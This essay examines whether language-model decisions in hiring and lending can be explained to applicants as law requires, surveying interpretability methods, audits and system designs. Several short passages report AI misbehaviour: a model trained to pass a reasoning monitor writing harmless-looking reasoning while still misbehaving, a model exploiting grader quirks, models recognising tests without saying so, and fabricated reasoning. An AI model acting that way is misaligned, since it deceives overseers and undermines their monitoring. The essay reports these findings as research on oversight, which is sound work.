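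The same models estimated average salaries 1 to 3% higher for the male versions, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues found that models favoured women for interviews. An employer can't assume that its own model favours men or women, and has to test it.

### People invent reasons too

Defenders of self-explanations can reply that people also make up reasons, and that the law accepts those. There is good evidence that people do this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 argument that people often can't observe what shaped their judgements and instead infer a plausible cause. In later experiments by Johansson and colleagues, people chose a face, and the researchers secretly swapped it for one they had turned down. Many didn't notice and explained why they had chosen the new face.

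*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which 50 people compared chatbot answers. One person picked an answer about how Venus came to be associated with the Devil. The researchers then showed this person the rejected answer as if it were the one they had picked, and the person praised it as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors.

These experiments don't show that people invent all their reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* cites a 2021 study in which people's reports of their choices reflected both real traces of the decision and what the researchers told them afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues' results suggest that language models' reports are likewise partly informed and partly wrong.

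The second part of the reply is weaker, because the law doesn't treat a reason as correct just because a person gave it. American law requires accurate reasons from loan officers too, so an invented reason is unlawful. It is also very hard to prove, because an officer would remember the earlier versions if shown the same file a hundred times with only the surname changed.

An employer can check a model's stated reasons, and it seems reasonable to expect more of a company that can do this than of one that can't. The stakes are also higher with a model, since an officer's blind spot affects only the cases that officer handles, while a model's may affect everyone who applies.

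### What a self-explanation is good for

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) suggests treating a model's rationale as a possible reason, useful for communication and for generating hypotheses. The employer could treat "her last relevant job ended four years ago" as a hypothesis and test it by changing the job's end date to last year and running each version of the CV through the model 100 times. If the model recommended an interview 10 times for the original and 70 times for the new version, the employer would have good evidence that the date mattered. If the numbers were about the same, the employer shouldn't send her that reason.

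It would still need to test other parts of the CV, because a factor missing from the model's account might matter more. It should also try changing several things at once, or the applicant could end up like the family with the house.

A chain of thought can also provide a warning. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast often discussed applicants' likely ethnicity openly, and in university admissions sometimes counted it in their favour. An employer that finds such a passage has a reason to investigate, even if the factor turns out not to have affected the decision. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, but testing any claim that they explain a decision.

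That warning may disappear if developers train models to write reasons that look acceptable. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded a model for reasoning that passed a monitor. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while it kept misbehaving. Letting companies meet a legal duty to explain with the model's own words would give developers an incentive to train models this way.

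A chain of thought that does not mention a factor is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it. To show that its model disregards religion, a lender has to vary the religion in many applications and count how often the decision changes.

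## How much can be learned from a model's internals and training data?

Varying an applicant's religion and counting the changed decisions examines only the model's inputs and outputs. The company that runs the model can also save every number the network computes while it processes a CV. These numbers, called activations, are a complete record of the computation, but people can't understand them just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the computations behind them.

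Atakishiyev and colleagues distinguish this research from local explanation, which concerns one output. The European right to an explanation is also local, in that it concerns one decision. The questions to ask of each method below are therefore whether it could give one person a true, concise and intelligible account of that decision, and who would have the access to run it.

### Probes

A probe checks whether a model's activations contain a particular piece of information. Suppose the CVs in a recruitment system have no names, and the software maker wants to know whether the activations still reveal an applicant's sex. It takes 1,000 CVs from people whose sex it knows, runs each through the model, and saves the vector for the last token at one layer. It then fits a formula that turns each vector into a probability:

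p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the vector, w is a list of weights (one for each number in x), and b is a constant. Software adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known answers. This is logistic regression, which lenders have long used to build credit scorecards.

The software maker then tries the probe on CVs it held back. The usual score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen woman's CV above a randomly chosen man's, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used this score on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a newspaper headline had appeared on the front page.

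A probe can find only what someone has trained it to look for, and it may learn to detect something else. If most of the women in the sample played netball, a probe trained to detect sex may detect netball instead. A more basic problem is that a model can represent a fact without using it in a given decision. Its activations might encode an applicant's sex because that helps it choose between "he" and "she" in a letter, even if this has no effect on whether it recommends an interview.

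The statement "The model's activations indicated that you are a woman" could therefore be true, short and clear without explaining why the person was rejected. It would still give an auditor a good reason to investigate. Running a probe requires access to the activations. The developer has this access, and so does anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights, but an employer that buys answers through an online service normally doesn't.

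### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers must choose the concept a probe looks for, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to discover concepts without that choice. It relies on superposition, the idea that each concept has its own pattern across many neurons. Researchers call these patterns features. The inputs of a credit model are also called features, but in this section the word means a pattern inside a network.

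The autoencoder is a second network. Its first half takes an activation vector x and computes a strength a(i) for each of thousands or millions of features, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each feature's pattern by its strength and adds up the results, which gives a rebuilt vector x̂. In the standard version, training minimizes:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ a(i)

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate every feature slightly on every input, and the features would be no easier to interpret than the neurons.

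The two-neuron network described earlier stored "career break" as (1, 0) and "management experience" as (−0.5, 0.87), so a CV with both produces the activations (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has found the right patterns can rebuild these activations exactly with two features of strength 1. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.2, compared with about 1 for using no features. But if λ is 2, the loss with both features is 4, so the autoencoder does better by leaving them out, and the account omits the career break.

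Training doesn't give the features names. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label, which may be too broad or wrong.

One way to check an autoencoder is to put the rebuilt activations back into the model and see how well it still predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model predict about as poorly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The information the autoencoder loses might include the reason for a rejection.

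Researchers can also check whether the features help with a practical task. Kantamneni and colleagues built probes from autoencoder features instead of raw activations, using the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression. For each task, they picked the method that did best on one set of data and then scored it on another, as someone using the methods in practice would have to.

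When the autoencoder probes were among the choices, they were chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. They didn't help when examples were scarce or unbalanced, and they did no better than logistic regression when examples were mislabelled. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data, for instance because the text was in another language.

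The feature labels show some of what went wrong. In a task to detect whether an English sentence contained "living room", the eight selected features included one for materials used in scientific experiments. A probe that kept only the most relevant feature scored 0.024 higher on changed data.

Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other tasks, and finding a concept nobody had thought of is a different task from detecting a known one. But their result was part of a wider loss of confidence in autoencoders. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists an update in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for autoencoders and deprioritized that research.

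In 2026 some researchers questioned whether autoencoders are necessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its best-known evidence for superposition, such as a neuron in an image model that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. He attributes such neurons to the model's design. With ordinary improvements to the design and no change in size or training data, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

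Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for language models, arguing that their neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a practical test in which selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

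If these researchers are right, Herrera was wrong to think that the opacity of a network's representations is irreducible. That would help science a great deal, but it would help the rejected applicant only modestly. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a relative of the autoencoder and found on the order of a hundred active features per token. At that rate, a 300-token prompt would have some 30,000 active features, and a list of them would have the same fault as the complex formula that the European Court rejected. Somebody would have to pick the few that mattered, and an autoencoder doesn't show which those are. Only people with the model's activations and a trained autoencoder could even make the list.

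### Switching a feature off

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers change it while the model is running. They add a multiple of its pattern d to the activations and let the rest of the calculation continue:

x′ = x + c · d

A negative c weakens the feature or pushes it below zero, and a positive c strengthens it. If the answer changes, the feature can affect the answer, which a probe cannot show.

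In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the wrong answers to features for harm and refusal, which together turned the model's attention away from the correct option. Suppressing a single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. They call the work preliminary, but few explanations of a language model have passed such a direct test.

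An employer with the same access could suppress a "career break" feature and rerun an applicant's CV. If the probability of "No" fell from 0.8 to 0.3, the feature would have some influence. The employer also wouldn't have to choose text to replace the break.

But researchers must now choose how large a change to make. They often set a feature well below zero, a value it may never reach when the model runs on its own. A feature that matters after such a change may have mattered little in the original run.

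*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can mislead. The team studied a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the quirks of an automated grader, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". When the team suppressed the features that represented the grader's quirks, the answer changed to "vegetables".

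The team's analysis indicated that the pathway from pleasing the grader to choosing chocolate was quite weak. The choice came mostly from ordinary recipe features, which training had apparently linked directly to chocolate. Suppressing a feature can reverse an answer even if that feature wasn't the main reason for it, which matters a good deal where the law requires principal reasons.

Altering a model's activations and observing how its output changes could support a short, true explanation of one decision, such as "the gap in your employment lowered your chances". The employer could usually get the same explanation more easily by editing the dates in the CV and rerunning the model many times. Altering activations makes more sense for features that are hard to edit cleanly in the text, such as a writing style that suggests a particular social class. It requires permission to change the activations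 as well as read them, so in practice the developer has to do it unless the weights are public.

### From Dallas to Austin

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features lead to one another and finally to an answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model first worked out that Dallas is in Texas or had just memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

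The first step was to train a substitute for part of the model. A language model's attention layers alternate with blocks of neurons that process each token's vector. The substitute predicts the output of those blocks using 30 million readable features. As with an autoencoder, its training balances reconstruction error against a sparsity penalty.

Next, the researchers ran the prompt and recorded which features were active. They added "error nodes" to make up the difference between the substitute's results and the model's, and kept the attention weights from the original run.

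With attention fixed, the direct effects on each feature simply add up, rather like points on a scorecard. The effect of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection. The resulting network of features and effects is called an attribution graph. Software removes the parts that contribute least, and the researchers group and label the rest by hand.

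For this prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas", and then from "Texas" and "capital" to "say Austin". So far this was a claim about the substitute. To test it, the team intervened on the features in the real model:

| Change to the model's features | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Words that aren't capitals |
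| Suppress "Texas" and activate "California" | Sacramento |

This is strong evidence that the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step. But the graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed this step. The explanation that the model worked out the state first is therefore true but incomplete, even for such a simple question. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel pathways in almost every prompt they investigated.

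The method's reach is easier to judge from its failures:

- The largest substitute for a small 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the model itself on 50% of prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easy ones.
- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
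- A graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Removing nine-tenths of the nodes typically loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains, and what remains can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The first and third figures are from Ameisen and colleagues, who also explain what the method omits. It takes the attention weights as given, so a graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. For a CV, the omitted part could be the most important, because an applicant may well want to know why the model gave so much weight to a two-year gap and so little to the ten years of work before it.

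Circuit tracing can sometimes expose a false explanation. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues found the model working backwards from an answer to invent an intermediate calculation that would lead to it. Someone who read only the model's written reasoning would have thought the answer came from that calculation. Such evidence would be very useful to a court-appointed expert like the one in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case.

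At best, circuit tracing could give one person a true account of one decision, which an expert could summarise in two sentences. The expert would have to judge what to leave out, and for most prompts the method might not produce a satisfying account to summarise. That success rate is too low for a duty that applies to everyone who asks. For a closed model, only the developer could try circuit tracing, because only it has the weights needed to train the substitute model.

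### Turning activations into sentences

The newest methods produce words instead of a graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly. The lens averages these tables over many token positions. The new version discards groups of positions that give poor results, and it recovers the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

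Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. They train the two copies together, rewarding accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations.

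The training doesn't explicitly reward faithful or easily interpreted descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative as training went on. They could also reveal traits that a model had inferred about its user, such as gender or occupation. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output. The team backed up these findings with other methods, which seems wise.

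A description like this is closer to a refusal letter than any other output of an interpretability tool. It is short and anyone can read it. That readability is also a danger, because a language model wrote the description and it can be plausible but false. Even an accurate description has the same weakness as a probe, since the activations may have represented the applicant as a mother while the decision depended on something else. The team has released trained versions of the tool for popular open models, so an outside expert could run one if the employer used such a model. For closed models, access again depends on the developer.

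### Which training texts produced the answer?

Nobody chose to make the employer's model favor "I built" over "we built", so the preference must have come from its training. Two kinds of tool can be used to look for the source there.

The simpler kind of tool for tracing a model's reply to its training data looks for matching text. OLMoTrace, which the non-profit Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, works with the institute's OLMo models because their training data are public. It finds long stretches of a reply that occur word for word in the training data. It then keeps the least common ones and shows the documents that contain them. This takes seconds, and anybody can check the result by reading the documents.

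A match shows that a training text resembles the output, not that it caused the output. Suppose the model writes that "unexplained gaps raise questions about commitment", and the tool finds those exact words on a careers blog. If thousands of other pages give the same advice in different words, the model would probably have written something similar without the blog. The texts that led the model to treat gaps as a bad sign may not share any phrases with its reply.

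Some invented examples show how the two can come apart:

| | Shares wording with the output | Doesn't share wording |
|---|---|---|
| Removing it would change the output | The only source of a quotation that the model memorized | A set of sample hiring decisions that taught the model to mark down gaps |
| Removing it would change nothing | One of 1,000 copies of a stock phrase | A recipe for lentil soup |

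Influence functions address causation directly. They estimate how the probability of an output would change if the developer had trained the model without a given text. Retraining the model once for each document would give the answer, but no one can afford that for a large model. The estimate for removing a text z from n training texts is:

Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and f is the logarithm of the output's probability. ∇f(θ) describes how a small change in each parameter would affect f, and ∇L(z, θ) describes how training on the text z changes each parameter. H measures how strongly the rest of the training data constrain the parameters. If training on the text shifts the parameters in directions that make the output more likely, removing the text makes the output less likely.

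The Hessian matrix, H, has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters, H has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to modern machine learning in 2017, and Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters in 2023.

The Anthropic results show why matching text isn't enough to identify the training passages that influenced an output. For smaller models, the most influential passages often shared phrases with the output, while for larger ones they were more often related in theme. A passage containing the right phrases could also have almost no influence if those phrases came in the opposite order from the prompt and reply.

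With small models, researchers can check an estimate of a text's influence by retraining the model without that text. For neural networks, the estimate and the retraining result often disagree. The formula assumes that training has settled at a single best set of parameters, which it seldom does. Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that the estimates come closer to predicting how a finished model would shift if someone nudged it away from the text. That is still a causal effect, but it differs from the effect of never having trained on the text.

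Neither tool helps the rejected applicant much. Even a perfect result would tell her only where a criterion came from, but *Dun & Bradstreet* entitles her to know what the employer applied to her own data. It matters that the model learned to mark down employment gaps from old hiring decisions only once somebody has established that it marked her down for a gap. Any single text also usually has very little influence, so a complete list of sources would be very long.

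Training-data tracing could matter more to someone whom a chatbot has falsely accused of theft. If a search finds no document linking that person to a theft, this supports the claim that the model made it up. If it finds one, the person knows whom to ask for a correction. But the search requires access to the training data, which most developers don't share, and the public summary that the AI Act requires doesn't let anyone search for a particular sentence.

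### Why auditors get more out of this

An auditor can choose which question to ask and follow up a rough answer with a better test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, possibly because the model recognized the tests. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They could tell that the original result was misleadingly low without fully explaining any single answer.

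Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) use this as their motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They work at Google DeepMind, where the interpretability team had moved over the previous year from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them.

Anthropic's team has made a similar move. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring activations for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words, and finding the causes of specific incidents.

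One reason for the change is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer record of how models reach their answers. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Employers therefore can't rely as much on a model's stated reasons, and the tools that might replace those reasons aren't ready.

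Incident investigations come closest in this field to what the law requires, because investigators try to find out why a model did one particular thing. Anthropic has carried them out after models attacked real computer systems, using specialists with full access to the model. It is hard to imagine a company doing the same for each of 5,000 people who didn't get an interview.

A company also can't easily use these methods to clear itself. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that there was a "very significant likelihood" that circuit tracing would miss an important computation. If a lender's experts look inside its model and find no sign that religion affected a refusal, that is only weak evidence that religion had no effect.

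In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez (2026) argues that interpretability rarely connects understanding to action. He proposes tools that would let experts in a field, such as doctors or loan officers, question a model in their own terms and order corrections without knowing how it works. This is still a research agenda, but a loan officer with such a tool could answer a customer's follow-up question.

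The gap is even wider for agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, such as searching records, sending emails and updating accounts. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) think a full mechanistic understanding of agents is far off. They expect legal compliance to depend more on reconstructing what information an agent received, which tools it used and who approved its actions.

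## Can an organisation meet the duty without explaining the model?

The duties in European and American law concern decisions about people, so an organisation that can't explain its language model may still be able to explain its decisions. It can give the model a smaller task, use a different kind of model, or gather evidence about what the model does. Some of these arrangements satisfy the duty to explain, while others only avoid it.

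### Let the model read and a rule decide

A bank could use a language model only to find facts in an applicant's documents, have an employee check them, and then apply a written rule. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this kind of design "Model as Sensor". In the paper's version, the model must support each fact with a word-for-word quotation. Software checks that the quotation occurs in the document, and a rule accepts or rejects the fact.

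Suppose the bank keeps its crude rule of one point per £1,000 of yearly income, here before tax, minus 15 per missed payment, with a cutoff of 30. An applicant earns £30,000 from a job and £18,000 from freelance work, and has missed one payment. Her score depends on what the model finds in her payslips, invoices and bank statements:

| Income the model reports | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| £48,000, which is correct | 33 | Approve |
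| £38,000, her income after tax | 23 | Refuse |
| £30,000, because it overlooked the invoices | 15 | Refuse |

The bank can explain how the rule produced each decision by showing its arithmetic. It can't explain why the model picked the after-tax figure or overlooked the invoices. The applicant hardly needs that explanation as long as the letter lists the facts the rule used, because she knows her own income and can point out the mistake. A regulator has more reason to want it, since the model may make such mistakes more often with freelancers.

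The employee could easily miss both errors. The after-tax figure is in the documents, so its quotation passes the check. The missing invoices have no quotation, so the employee would have to read all the documents to notice them.

Models make errors like these. *UNIKIE-BENCH* (2026) describes a model that read a tax amount of 2.32 as 4.32 and one that entered a net total as the gross amount. *ExtractBench Pro* (2026) describes a system that returned one or two rows of revenue per company when the report had up to 52. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a fairly small open model extracted numbers from ultrasound reports with 92.7% accuracy. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 47% of files with ten numbers would have every number correct.

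Using several models doesn't fully solve the problem of omissions. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) looked at company filings that four systems agreed did not contain a certain loan condition, and estimated that about 5% of those filings did. Telling the model what to look for helps more. Hölter, Geis and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification*, tested four open models on invented medical bills, including 14 items that lacked required information. One Gemma model recognised 13 of the 14 with a list of the requirements and 7 without it.

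Splitting the work can improve accuracy or reduce it. Handschuh and colleagues report that a model working alone on 100 agreements failed all six questions that asked for a complete list. When the model only extracted the facts, and rules compiled the lists, all ten answers were correct. In the billing study, however, the Gemma model was right on 35 of 36 cases alone but only 28 as part of the split system. A medical model improved from 19 correct cases alone to 22 in the split system, and its wrongful approvals fell from 14 to 5.

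This design can satisfy both *Dun & Bradstreet* and Regulation B if the rule really determines the outcome, because the bank can then state which data it used and how. That holds only while the fields the model fills in are factual. If one of them is "How reliable does this person seem, from 1 to 10?", the rule is still readable, but the decision comes from the model's score.

The same problem arises if the model interprets the bank's policy. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes a system for corporate loans that extracts rules from a bank's policies and checks loan files against them. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) propose a safer division of work, in which a model drafts the rules once, experts test them, and ordinary software applies them to everyone. Their company, Aethis, sells such a system.

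### Use a model that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. She argued that a post-hoc explanation can't match a complex model everywhere, because if it could, nobody would need the complex model. She also rejected the common belief that readable models must be less accurate.

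Her argument relies on the fact that many different models often predict about equally well from the same data. This is called the Rashomon effect, and it is the subject of *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). If thousands of models are equally good at predicting loan defaults, one of them may well be simple. This is more likely when the outcome is partly unpredictable. Borrowers default because they fall ill or lose their jobs, which no application form records in advance, so a more complex model can't predict much better.

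*Falling Trees* (2026) cites proofs that competitive simple models exist for noisy data in tables. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) reports that experiments, particularly on tables, have achieved high accuracy with readable models. But Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, writes that more complex models tend to be more accurate, so people must trade performance against explanation.

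Douglas may be right about images and text, but a lender can test whether he is right about credit files. It can train a readable model and a complex one on the same past loans, then compare them on loans that neither was trained on. If the readable model misses two more defaults per thousand loans, that is the accuracy the lender would give up for a model it can explain.

A readable model satisfies the duties more completely than any other option here, although the bank still has to turn a formula into plain language and choose a baseline for its reason codes. The main objection is that some decisions depend on text, such as a cover letter or an account of why a business had a bad year, which a model with a fixed list of features can't use. A language model can turn some of that text into features, but the bank then again has to check what it extracted.

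### Defend the decision instead of describing the model

Łukasz Górski, a researcher at the University of Warsaw, argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that technical explanations are a "regulatory fiction" because they let a company formally comply without telling the customer anything she can use. In earlier studies that he cites, lawyers looked at passages that software had highlighted as important and didn't know how to interpret them. He wants lenders to justify refusing a loan by setting out the facts and the relevant law and contract terms, then explaining how these lead to the decision.

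Górski compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a judge who relies on an expert witness. People accept a judge's written reasons without an account of the judge's brain activity, even though intuition or bias may have influenced the judgment. But the judge can't simply write that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks the bank should meet the same standard.

EU law gives him some support. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate financial information, and data protection authorities ask controllers in their guidelines to say why they consider their data pertinent. A lender giving a good justification would tell the applicant that past borrowers with a missed payment defaulted more often. She could dispute that claim, which a list of SHAP values wouldn't include.

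But a lender can nearly always write a justification for a refusal, whatever caused it. In the loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model cited the same debt ratio to justify refusing one application and approving another that differed only in the applicant's religion. Górski concedes that a language model could write "seemingly convincing" justifications and might invent facts. A higher court can also review a judge's reasons and overturn the result, whereas a refused applicant usually has to start by asking the lender to reconsider.

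A lender that gives only a justification therefore avoids the duty to report what it "actually applied" or "actually considered". One way to test a justification is to apply it to the other applicants. If the bank approved people with the same debt ratio and otherwise similar files, the ratio doesn't explain this refusal. If the justification separates the approvals from the refusals, the bank could adopt it as its rule and stop using the model to decide. Górski's plan to add a layer of logical rules is a step in this direction.

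### Keep a record of each step

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result. It might read an applicant's email, request her credit report, search the bank's policies and draft a refusal. Syed and colleagues count missing audit trails and loan decisions that nobody can audit among the characteristic failures of agents. To reconstruct a case later, the bank would need:

- the full prompt at every step, including standing instructions
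- the documents the agent retrieved, in the version it read
- every tool call and its result, including calls that failed
- the exact model version and its settings
- the name of whoever approved each action, and what they saw at the time

Sometimes this record is enough to explain the decision. If the agent requested the credit report of another woman with the same name, the log contains the wrong file number, and nobody has to look inside the model to find the error. The record of failed calls matters because "no missed payments found" means something different from "the credit agency didn't respond".

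Recording the model version doesn't reveal every change to the model. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's accuracy on the same insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, although its name and version number stayed the same. Handschuh and colleagues use software that stores each of the model's answers and can replay a case from them. A replay shows what happened, but not what the model would have answered if, for example, the applicant had earned more.

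Many systems also attach citations to their answers. A citation can prove that a document exists, that the system retrieved it, and that a quoted sentence appears in it, but not that the model relied on the sentence or that the sentence supports the conclusion. The document may also be wrong, or the system may not have retrieved an exception for freelancers in the next paragraph of the policy.

Even an automatic check of quotations proves little about their relevance. The check that Hölter and colleagues built accepts any passage that occurs word for word and contains at least one letter or digit, so in principle it would accept the single word "the". The study didn't score whether the quotations were relevant.

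Good records do much to meet the requirement in Article 86 of the AI Act to explain the system's role in a decision. They also show which data the bank used, which is part of what *Dun & Bradstreet* requires, but not how the model got from the data to its recommendation. The Act's logging duty, in Article 12, applies to high-risk uses such as lending only from December 2027.

### Change one fact and count

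A lender can test for other influences the same way as for religion, by changing one fact and counting the decisions that flip. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) did something close to this with 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They gave four small open models two versions of each application. One described the applicant's own neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and the other described a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The applicant's finances stayed the same.

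Three of the four models refused the first version significantly more often. The gap was largest for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, compared with 34.0% when the neighbourhood was mostly White.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate but gave different reasons. Among applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York that it refused in both versions, it cited "Other" for 51.3% of the original versions and 7.7% of the White ones. An applicant cannot check or dispute "Other", which without further detail would hardly count as a specific reason under Regulation B. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often for some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed both problems.

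Telling the models to ignore the neighbourhood didn't reliably help. It cut Llama-3.1-8B's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 percentage points but slightly increased the gap for Qwen2.5-7B.

The gaps may well be smaller at a real lender, because the prompts left out credit scores and savings, stated the share of minority residents outright, and weren't in the format the models had learned in training. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for multiple testing.

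When these models ranked four candidates, the order of the list affected the ranking about as much as race did, if not more. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 of a place on average. When the models were given an obvious test and asked what the request was for, their answers described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so an audit may not show how a model treats real applicants.

Results also don't carry over from one task to another. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every later model either had no significant gap or favoured Black names. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names most, by 3.01 points, yet it had the largest gap against minority neighbourhoods in the mortgage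 audit.

Behavioural audits satisfy laws about how a system treats groups, such as New York City's requirement for bias audits of automated hiring tools, and they can provide evidence in a discrimination case. But they don't meet the duty to explain a decision to one person. A lender could check whether an applicant's neighbourhood affected its decision by rerunning her file with the neighbourhood changed, but it would still have to find the other factors that mattered.

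In *Rule of Thumb*, Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) try to explain individual decisions from past ones. The team includes the three researchers who proposed counterfactual explanations. The team's software fits a simple model that predicts a system's answers by adding up a contribution from each feature, much like a scorecard. It needs no extra runs of the system, whereas SHAP needs 500 by default for each explanation. In one test, the software highlighted the words in CVs that best predicted whether GPT-4.1 nano would pass an applicant for an IT job.

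The team says that the method meets specific requirements of leading AI regulations. That seems too strong a claim under *Dun & Bradstreet*, because a word can predict a refusal without causing it. If applicants who mention netball have less experience, "netball" will predict refusals even if the word has no effect on the model's decisions. The method is better suited to helping an auditor decide what to test.

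### Have a person review the decision

The GDPR and the AI Act both rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether they do, using 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair or a discriminatory AI. According to the team's summary, they followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether the AI was fair or discriminatory.

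According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but didn't eliminate it. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

Other studies have found both more and less deference:

- *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with a racially biased AI chose its preferred candidates up to 90% of the time. Without AI, they chose equally across groups.
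- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra effort.
- *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people trusting automation too much and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs.
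- An article in The Parliament Magazine reports that British child welfare experts did correct a system's wrong advice.

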